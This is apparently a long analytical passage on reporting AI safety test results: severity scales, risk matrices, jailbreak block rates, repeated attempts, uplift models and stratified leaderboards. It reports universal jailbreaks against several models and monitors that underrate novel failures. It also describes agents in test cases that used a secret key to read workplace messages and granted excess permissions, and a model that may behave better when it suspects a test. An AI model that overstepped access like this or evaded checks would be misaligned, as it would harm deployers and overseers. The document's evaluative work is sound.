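These percentages have the same denominator problem as mean severity, because they are shares of unsafe answers. The result still holds here because GPT-5 Thinking also gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than o3 on the biology prompts. Its rate of moderate-or-high-harm answers per prompt must therefore be lower than o3's by more than 1 − 14.7/42.7, or about two-thirds. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues also give severity as a share of all answers and report the same shift towards milder classes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals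 to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, shows severity only as a share of unsafe answers.

Human reviewers provide the best evidence that the training itself was responsible. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The figures for the production pair were 90% and 85%. The share of all answers they rated clearly unsafe fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% in the production pair. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, so the result does not depend on how the company defines unsafe answers. But OpenAI chose them for their record in general office work, so they might not recognise a dangerous detail in an answer about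 virology.

The study supports the claim that training can make the remaining failures milder. The size of the effect is less certain, because the largest improvements come from the pair of production models, and OpenAI designed the method, the tests and the graders. The prompts also came from ordinary use, and determined attackers might push the same models towards worse answers.

### Severity in later system cards

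OpenAI has continued to use safe-completions, but for chat answers it publishes less about severity than the study did. The main measure in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same month, is the share of answers that do not break policy. One of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be low in severity. Readers have to trust this judgement, because the company did not publish how many outputs the researchers read or how many fell at each severity level.

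The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra also score chat answers in disallowed-content tests by whether they break policy. If an update made failures half as severe but no less frequent, these scores would not change.

OpenAI does grade severity for agents. It takes real coding tasks from its own staff, has a new model continue them in a simulated environment, and uses an AI monitor to rate any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports slightly more misalignment in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 Thinking, nearly all of it low in severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI links this partly to the model's greater persistence and describes the absolute rates as low, but does not state them in its account of the result.

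The Astra card has the fullest figures. Across 54,218 matched tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Astra also had fewer flags at levels 1 and 2, at 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol. Because these are rates per task, they show that severe and mild failures both became rarer, and no choice of weights would reverse the comparison. Total harm falls by about 32% if a flag at level 3 or above counts as ten lesser ones, and by about 50% if it counts as a thousand.

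Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so part of the improvement could be due to Astra behaving better when it suspects a test. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task where either model's reasoning mentioned such a suspicion, and level 3 flags were still about 57% lower for Astra. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so the check cannot rule out this effect.

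The level 3 rate rose between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the published figures do not show by how much. The reported rate increased more than tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.135%. However, OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its levels are not directly comparable with those of earlier cards, and by the time of the Astra card it had raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

The monitor can also misjudge severity. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes a check on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled level 3. The monitor rated each transcript ten times, and 97.6% of those ratings were level 3 or above. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate misbehaviour nobody had foreseen. The monitor still put 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them level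 3. Staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated level 3 or 4, so they could have missed a new and serious kind of failure because the monitor had rated it as minor.

### Why severity levels are not amounts

The numbers on a severity scale are usually only ranks. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale does not specify by how much. Suppose a company grades the losses its agent causes on five levels: level 1 is under $100, level 2 under $1,000, level 3 under $10,000, level 4 under $100,000, and level 5 anything above that. (The scale and the cases below are invented.) Moving from level 1 to level 2 may add a few hundred dollars to the loss, while moving from level 4 to level 5 may add hundreds of thousands.

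Averaging severity ranks can make the more harmful agent look better. One agent has three failures at level 3, with losses of $5,000 each. Another has two failures at level 1, with losses of $50 each, and one at level 5, with a loss of $200,000. The second agent has the better average rank, 2.3 against 3, but its total losses are more than 13 times as large. Averaging assumes that every step on the scale is equal, which nobody has shown to be true.

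Averages can also make a real improvement look negligible. The human reviewers in the safe-completions study rated answers from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). In the controlled pair, the average rose only from 2.51 to 2.57, but the share of answers with the worst rating fell by a third. The average changed little because most answers were safe under both kinds of training.

Some scales do not rank behaviour by how much damage it does. OpenAI puts agent behaviour at level 3 if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, and at level 4 if the monitor judges it to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Level 4 therefore does not always mean more damage than level 3. An agent that carelessly deletes a company's data would be at level 3, while one that has begun to carry out a hidden plan could be at level 4 before it has broken anything. This order is reasonable because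 such a plan may be a warning of much worse to come.

In OpenAI's agent tests, the developer defines what counts as severe, and an AI model applies the definitions. Deployers may judge severity differently. In one level 3 case in the Astra card, an agent took a service's secret key and used it to read workplace messages. In another, the agent gave an automated helper wider permissions than its job required. A hospital might consider the first case far worse, because its messages could contain patients' details. Published examples like these let deployers rank the harms themselves, which they couldn't do from a severity number alone.

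A safer way to report ranked severity is to define each level and give its number of failures per request tested. If a developer wants a total, it should state the weight it gives each level and show whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The format is popular largely because it is easy to read and requires no precise numbers.

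In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argued that assigning a severity band to an uncertain outcome always involves subjective judgement, so two people may give the same hazard opposite ratings.

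An invented example shows how the ranking can go wrong. A matrix splits likelihood at 50% and severity at 50 on a scale of 100. It rates a hazard "low" if both are below the line and "medium" if only one is. A hazard with a likelihood of 45% and a severity of 45 has an expected harm of about 20 and is rated low. A second hazard, with a likelihood of 2% and a severity of 60, has an expected harm of 1.2 and is rated medium. A developer that followed the ratings would deal with the second hazard first, although its expected harm is about one-seventeenth of the first's.

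Cox found that matrices perform worst when more severe hazards tend to be rarer. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that its user would do better to choose at random. AI failures often follow this pattern. In the Astra test, behaviour at levels 1 and 2 was more than 200 times as common as behaviour at level 3.

Others have tried to improve the matrix. *Improving risk matrices* (E. S. Levine, 2012) proposed logarithmic scales, on which each band's values are a fixed multiple of the previous band's, such as ten times. Adding a hazard's two band numbers then corresponds to multiplying its likelihood by its severity. With tenfold bands, two hazards in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in risk, but a hazard whose band numbers add up to at least two more than another's is always the larger risk. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Nijs Jan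 Duijm, 2015) accepted many of the criticisms and offered advice on choosing bands and colours. It also suggested a diagram with continuous scales, which shows each hazard as a point so that band edges can't distort the comparison.

Given these replies, the matrix is a reasonable tool for a first sorting of hazards, especially when nobody has better data. It is still a poor way to report test results, because a tester who has counted failures already knows the rate and loses information by converting it to a band.

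The severity classes in the safe-completions study have a similar weakness, because they merge likelihood and severity into one rating. An answer belongs in the lowest class if the worst outcome would be minor or if harm is extremely unlikely, and in the highest class if the worst outcome would be very serious. An answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe seems to fit both classes. When the share of high-harm answers falls, a reader cannot tell whether the possible outcomes became less serious or only less likely. Multiplying these ratings by the likelihood of real-world harm, as in the expected-harm formula, would also count likelihood twice.

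### Equal expected harm, different worst outcomes

Even a perfect estimate of expected harm can leave out information a deployer needs. In an invented example, a small firm is choosing between two payment agents and has records of 10,000 tasks for each. Agent P lost $100 in each of 500 tasks and $1,000 in each of another 50. Agent Q lost $100 in each of 500 tasks and $50,000 in one other. Each agent lost $100,000 in total, or $10 per task.

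For a bank with thousands of such agents, the two may be equally good. A firm with $20,000 in its account could survive any single mistake by P, but one mistake by Q would bankrupt it. The difference becomes visible in a table that gives the chance of a loss at least as bad as each amount:

| Loss in one task | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent Q with a $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100 | 5.50% | 5.01% | 5.01% |
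| At least $1,000 | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least $5,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least $50,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Expected loss per task | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.50 |

Agent Q looks better in the first two rows and worse in the next two. The last column shows the effect of adding a spending limit. The limit leaves the failure rate at 5.01%, but it nearly halves the expected loss and removes the outcome that would have closed the firm. Engineers also consider frequency and severity together for dams and chemical plants when they plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

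This kind of table also works with ranked levels, since "level 3 or worse" has a clear meaning even if nobody knows how much worse level 3 is than level 2. OpenAI's count of flags at level 3 or above is one row of such a table. For harms such as a biological attack, testers cannot fill in the most important row by counting, because they cannot wait for the event to happen. The developer has to estimate that row from threat models and expert judgement, and should mark it as an estimate.

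Rare losses are also easy to miss in agent tests. If Agent Q has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 on each task, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including such a loss. A developer that reports "no losses above $1,000" should therefore state how many tasks it ran.

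## What a block rate says about the chance of harm

A block rate is the share of tested prompts that were blocked. Drawing conclusions about real-world harm from it requires further assumptions, any of which can be wrong even if the testers counted correctly. The table lists increasingly strong claims based on a hypothetical block rate of 95%.

| Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The system blocked 95% of the test prompts | The grader recognised the harmful answers |
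| The safeguard did the blocking | Without the safeguard, the system would have answered these prompts |
| A real attempt has a 5% chance of success | Real attackers' prompts work as often as the testers' prompts |
| Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of success | The attempts are independent of one another |
| The system gives a certain number of harmful answers a month | The developer knows how often people make such requests, and real requests fail as often as test prompts |
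| The safeguard prevents a certain amount of harm | The blocked answers would have helped, and attackers don't get the same help another way |

### Relative and absolute reduction

The absolute reduction is the baseline failure rate minus the failure rate with the safeguard, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline. A fall from 80% to 4% and a fall from 0.8% to 0.04% are both relative reductions of 95%, but the first prevents 76 failures in every 100 requests and the second prevents fewer than one. (These numbers are invented.)

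In early 2025, Anthropic published a test of its "constitutional classifiers", which filter a model's inputs and outputs. They are trained on artificial examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested them on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the lower figure as 4.4%, which is an absolute reduction of 81.6 percentage points and a relative reduction of 94.9%.

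The baseline model had no classifiers but still had its refusal training, so the result measures what the classifiers added, not the effect of all the safeguards together. The researchers had also discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a version of the model trained to help with anything. That makes sense in a test of a filter, because a jailbreak that never works reveals little about the filter. But it raises the baseline, so the 86% baseline is not an estimate of how often jailbreak attempts succeed in ordinary use.

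A second test in the same paper had a much lower baseline. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that a red team had sent to an earlier version of the classifiers. The model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. The version trained to help with anything did so for only about 16%, probably because many of the reworded questions no longer asked for anything harmful. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5%.

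| Test | Failure rate without classifiers | Failure rate with classifiers | Block rate with classifiers | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 81.6 points |
| Red-team prompts | 14% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 13.5 points |

The second test has the better block rate, yet the classifiers prevented only about a sixth as many failures per 100 prompts. The relative reduction is nearly the same in both tests, which is some evidence that it carries over from one set of prompts to another better than the number of failures prevented does. But there were only two tests, and they used different versions of the classifiers. The earlier version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have released it. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

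A developer should report both the relative and absolute reductions, along with the failure rates with and without the safeguard. The relative reduction alone can make a safeguard look important even when the model would rarely have helped without it, and the absolute reduction depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose.

### Why the successor's results are hard to compare

A year later, Anthropic's researchers tested an improved system but counted "high-risk vulnerabilities" instead (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). These are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teams found 13 in 695,000 queries to a system of the older design and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell 73%, from about 19 to about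 5 per million queries.

These rates are not comparable to the 4.4%. The 198,000 queries include all the trial and error that led to the one successful attack, and an attacker who has found such an attack can reuse it. Treating the result as a block rate would give 99.9995%, which is almost useless for estimating the risk from someone who already has the attack.

The researchers also report how long the search took. On the older design, red teams found four attacks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. On the new system they found no such attack in roughly 1,700 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. How reassuring these results are depends on who was searching. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial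 effort and automated tools.

The choice of baseline also affects how large the reduction in refusals appears. In its January 2026 summary, Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% in 2025. But the older-design system that Cunningham and colleagues attacked for their robustness comparison refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The robustness improvement and the 87% drop are therefore measured against different systems, and a reader who combines them will overestimate how much the new system improved.

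### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 5% describes one attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

After 90 attempts, it is about 99%.

Repeated attempts also change what a relative reduction means. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at the success rates in Anthropic's test of generated jailbreaks, at least one success is practically certain without the classifiers. With them, the chance is 1 − 0.956^20, or about 59%. The classifiers reduce the average number of harmful answers by 95%, from about 17 to fewer than one, but they reduce the chance of getting at least one by only 41%. The 41% reduction is the relevant figure if one answer is enough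 to do the damage.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. It is too high when failures cluster in certain questions. Suppose that a safeguard always blocks half of all harmful questions and fails in 10% of attempts at the other half. (The numbers in this paragraph and the next are invented.) The average failure rate is still 5%, but someone who tries a random question 20 times has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 44%, chance of success, compared with 64% under the formula. The formula's result is also too high when developers ban attackers. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, closing an account after five blocked attempts lowers the overall chance from 64% to 23%, provided the attacker doesn't return.

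The formula gives too low a probability when attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point after each failed attempt, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 87%. Attackers can also learn from each other's published jailbreaks.

Anthropic's tests show signs of both effects. Before the automated tests, 183 active participants in a bounty programme spent two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions past the early classifiers. Four of their reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained one to the easiest, so success depended heavily on the question.

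Learning probably affected the results of a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic challenged anyone to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Learning may not explain the whole pattern, because working through the levels takes time and Anthropic offered prizes only from the third day. The 339 participants who passed at least one level had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system in total, so complete success was extremely rare per exchange, even though it took less than a week.

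Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. But real attackers have longer than a week.

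The formula probably overstates the danger from casual users, who repeat similar requests and soon give up, and understates the danger from determined attackers who share what works. Testers can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by measuring success over a stated number of attempts, as in the prompt-injection results for ten tries. They should also report whether they could change the prompt after a refusal.

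### Harms that take many answers

Some harms require an attacker to succeed many times. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model of a complex scientific process with sequential steps. Their most successful red-team member got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. They conclude that the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude if the process has many steps.

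A simplified version shows where this comes from. If the attacker needs a detailed answer at all ten steps, and each step independently has a 60% chance of yielding one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But if a jailbreak that works for the first step also works for the other nine, the chance is 60%, a hundred times as high. Universal jailbreaks create this dependence, which is why so much testing focuses on finding them. Sharma and colleagues offer their model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

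A jailbreak can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks of the kind that had exposed weaknesses in the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Someone following such answers would often go wrong, so counting each one as a full failure makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. The difference between the two jailbreaks also suggests that attackers could find ones that do less damage to the answers, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts already have.

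### How often people make the request

A failure rate doesn't measure how many people make the request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 grade the severity of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues object to calling pass-or-fail rates "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour and prefer terms such as "observed frequency", because the rates describe a sample of prompts that somebody chose.

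They also suggest weighting each rate by prevalence, the share of real requests that belong to the harm category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This covers the first two factors of the expected-harm formula but not severity. To illustrate it, Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their inputs.

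| Harm category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

The values that Yu and colleagues print for the last two rows, equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, do not follow from the formula. Correcting them makes sexual content, rather than violence, the largest source of harmful answers. The paper's general point still holds. The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimated number of harmful answers differs by a factor of about 800 between the top and bottom rows, mostly because people request some kinds of content much more often than others.

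The accuracy of the calculation depends on how closely the test prompts resemble real requests. A benchmark's prompts about sexual content may all be clear violations, while many real requests in that category are mild or permitted. The system would then give far fewer harmful answers than 9,000 per million. Prevalence also varies between products, since people ask a homework assistant different things from a general chatbot. The table also leaves out severity, so requests for help with biological weapons might matter most even if they come last in it.

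Two systems can score the same but differ widely in exposure, as Yu and colleagues show with an example about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the researchers' standard for a good response in 12.5% of answers. The researchers estimated 46,200 such interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they assumed that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 59% of the relevant teenagers and Claude Sonnet 5 reaches 3%. They describe these figures as illustrations of possible exposure, not observed use or actual harm.

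Which of the two numbers is more useful depends on the reader's decision. A school choosing an assistant for its pupils should treat the systems as equal on this measure, because its pupils will ask the same questions whichever one it picks. A health agency deciding which company to approach first has good reason to start with the one that reaches more teenagers.

Yu and colleagues also convert one failure rate into an expected cost. In an existing benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of the relevant tests. They assume a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are jailbreak attempts. That gives 36,000 attempts and 216 failures. If 0.2% of failures lead to legal action and the average award is about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. But the 1% covers jailbreak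 attempts on any subject, most of which have nothing to do with copyright, so this step probably inflates the result. Because the researchers list every factor, a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

### From evasion effort to risk

Prevalence weighting works for requests that are common enough to count. It is little use for a rare and determined attacker, who keeps trying after the first refusal. Whether safeguards stop such an attacker depends on whether they take so long to defeat that the attacker gives up or runs out of time.

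The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues tries to link safeguard test results to the chance of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant adds little to the risk of novices causing one kind of large-scale harm. The developer starts with the red team's curves of requests fulfilled over time and combines them into a single trend, which shows how long a user would need to spend evading the safeguards to get any given number of requests fulfilled.

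Experts on the threat then estimate how an attacker's chance of causing the harm grows with the time spent on the attempt. They do this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world where people have it without safeguards. The developer obtains a third curve by adding the evasion time:

chance with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance without safeguards after the working time alone

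Suppose that someone using the unprotected assistant would have a 10% chance of causing harm after three months. If getting past the safeguards for the same requests takes an extra six months, that person reaches a 10% chance after nine months.

The last ingredient is how long attackers are prepared to continue. The experts estimate a distribution of these times, and the developer averages the chance of success over it:

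risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Clymer and colleagues call the result the "uplift model". The uplift from a protected assistant is the risk with it minus the risk with no assistant at all. (Their printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since their definitions call for the curve without any assistant.)

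In the following example, safeguards triple the time that an attacker needs to reach any given point. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Time before the attacker gives up | Share of attackers | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
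| Average | | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.8% |

With ten attempts a year, the developer would expect 0.08 successes without the assistant, 0.72 with the unprotected assistant and 0.18 with the protected one. Release adds 0.64 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.10 with them. The safeguards therefore remove about 84% of the added risk, but very unevenly. They remove all of it for attackers who give up after a month, while attackers who persist for a year are still more than twice as likely to succeed as they would be with no assistant.

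These results can go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper keeps its red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A month would be fast enough in that case, but not for harms that someone could complete in a few days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

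### Guesses about attackers

The red team measures evasion time, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances of success without help, all from few real cases. In the invented example, suppose that 30% of attackers would persist for a year, not the assumed 10%, and 40% would give up after a month, not the assumed 60%. The protected assistant would then add 0.24 expected successes a year instead of 0.10, and the red team couldn't detect the error from its results.

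Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They first reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. This is persuasive, because a company that releases a system because of its block rate is also guessing how attackers will behave, but without writing the guess down where others can dispute it. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the method as one way, but not the only way, to connect test results to release decisions.

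Clymer and colleagues' second reply is that a developer can choose cautious values. They accept that some of the model's six main assumptions are false but think all of them can err on the side of caution. That requires the experts to know which direction is cautious and how far to go. For example, the model holds the number of attempts fixed whether or not the developer releases the assistant. If a capable assistant tempts people who would otherwise never have tried, the experts have to raise that number in advance, with little evidence of how much to raise it. Clymer and colleagues also warn that too much caution could lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

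Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Experiments that compare volunteers with and without an assistant could replace the experts' estimates for two of the curves, but they would not measure how many people want to cause the harm or how long those people would keep trying.

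### Whether the requests are representative

The evasion times also depend on the requests that the experts write. If the set leaves out a stage where the assistant is easy to misuse, the developer will overestimate the protection. In the bounty for Claude, more than seven times as many reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question as to the hardest. Ten questions like the hardest one would have made the same classifiers look much stronger.

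Clymer and colleagues recommend that the requests cover every stage of the route to harm, in the proportions an attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards should not see the requests, because it might tune the safeguards to the test. When real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes if it can show that its safeguards treat both the same way. The red team may use any input, so the test partly covers the many ways of asking for the same information.

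These measures work best for a harm with one well-understood route. Where there are many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If the red team cannot get help with that task, it probably cannot get help with harder ones in the same category, though that inference still depends on expert judgement or further tests. The method is also difficult to justify for harms that take only a few requests, because the time needed to evade the safeguards may be too short to deter anyone. A developer could use it for a months-long attempt to make a weapon, but would need different evidence for a scam that takes one convincing email.

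## Results by harm category and what a single score hides

A pooled score, which is one failure rate computed over all test cases, hides the difference when a system protects well against weapons requests but poorly against scams. A stratified result shows that difference by giving the failure rate and the number of cases for each subgroup of test cases. Testers can calculate both from the same answers, so stratified results need no extra testing unless some subgroups are too small to give a useful rate.

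### Choosing the subgroups

A subgroup should have its own row if protection is likely to differ there, if a failure there would be much worse, or if some readers have to make a decision about that subgroup alone. Harm categories usually meet all three conditions. Results should also be separated by language and interface because a safeguard may not cover every language or interface, and Davies found that robustness varies widely with the form of access. Separate rows for benign and malicious requests show whether a stricter filter stops attackers or mostly blocks ordinary users. Rows for attacker skill show how quickly protection weakens as attackers become more skilled.

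Testers cannot divide their results in every possible way. A hypothetical test of 1,200 requests, split across five harm categories, four languages, two interfaces and three levels of skill, would have ten requests for each of the 120 combinations. Choosing one or two main divisions and running smaller tests on the others is usually better. Testers can also merge similar subgroups if they give a reason. For example, FAR.AI treats radiological and nuclear threats as one category because they share technical concepts and call for similar safeguards. If a developer gives no reason, readers cannot rule out that it merged a weak category with a strong one to hide the weakness.

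Testers should fix the subgroups before they see any results, because chance alone makes some subgroups look unusually good or bad. Suppose a hypothetical system has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 subgroups, and testers send 50 requests in each. There is an 80% chance that at least one subgroup shows no failures, and a 54% chance that at least one shows a failure rate of 12% or more. If the subgroups were languages chosen after the results were in, a developer could advertise perfect protection in Portuguese and a critic could publicise a serious weakness in Korean, although the system's true failure rate is the same in both.

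The simplest remedy is to list the subgroups before testing and publish the results for every one. Testers may still notice another weakness later, for example in requests that contain code. They should report it, say that they found it after the test, and check it with new requests.

### What each row needs

Each row should give the number of requests, the number of failures, a confidence interval for the failure rate, and the grader's error rate for that subgroup. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

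Suppose a system fails on 12 of 400 fraud requests in English and 4 of 40 in Hindi. The failure rate is 3% in English (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) and 10% in Hindi (4.0% to 23.1%). The Hindi rate could be close to the English one or several times higher. A deployer with many Hindi-speaking users should ask for a larger test, but would not know to if the report gave only the percentages.

Cisco recommends labels that show how much data supports each subgroup's result. It also wants developers to publish results for each family of attacks with every model release, and to have people review any model whose failure rates under two test conditions differ by more than 15 percentage points. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but ignores severity. A failure rate of 0.1% under one condition and 5% under the other would not trigger a review, even if the requests were about nerve agents.

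### How pooling can reverse a finding

A developer tests an old and a new version of a system on 1,000 prompts each. Some prompts are easy to block and others are hard. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 16 of 800 failed (2%) | 27 of 900 failed (3%) |
| Hard prompts | 40 of 200 failed (20%) | 25 of 100 failed (25%) |
| All prompts | 56 of 1,000 failed (5.6%) | 52 of 1,000 failed (5.2%) |

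The new version had a higher failure rate on both kinds of prompt but a lower pooled failure rate, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. This happened because the second test contained half as many hard prompts. The testers may have had a good reason to change the mix, such as removing hard prompts that had leaked online, but the change hid the new version's worse results.

To remove the effect of the mix, the developer can apply both versions' failure rates to the same proportions of easy and hard prompts. With 80% easy and 20% hard prompts, the new version's rate would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for the old version. With 90% easy prompts, the rates would be 5.2% and 3.8%. The old version would have the lower rate with any mix because it has the lower rate in both groups, so the new version's lower pooled rate is not evidence that it is better. However, the groups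 are small enough that the differences within them could be due to chance, so the developer should retest before concluding that the new version is worse.

The same reversal can happen with data from real use. If skilled attackers leave for another service, the share of harmful requests that succeed may fall even though the safeguards have weakened. The lower figure would be accurate, but the safeguards would not have caused the drop.

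### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The *AI Security Leaderboard* keeps its harm categories separate throughout testing. FAR.AI assembled 72 requests for each of five categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests in each category are for specific technical information, with no stated purpose. Two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful.

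In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each company's latest model. A program had assembled 1,000 of them at random from a pool of mostly public methods, and an experienced red-team member had put together the other 500. Each category had 72 requests, and the testers first tried each jailbreak on 8 of them. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal for a given model and category if it works on at least 75% of the category's requests, or 54 of the 72.

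| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one category. The gap between providers is large in both columns, so it does not depend on who assembled the jailbreaks. The gap also supports FAR.AI's warning that attackers can move to a weaker model.

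FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns and reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals depend heavily on the mix of random and expert jailbreaks. If FAR.AI had tried 500 random and 1,000 expert jailbreaks, with the same success rates, the total for Grok 4.5 would have been about 800. The two percentages in each row are more informative because they show how much a model's protection depends on the attacker's skill.

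The totals also hide an exception in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 through either random or expert-guided search. The random search also found none there for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it revealed no difference between the four models in that category. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a cheap attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. A reader would naturally assume that the attack was universal in biology too.

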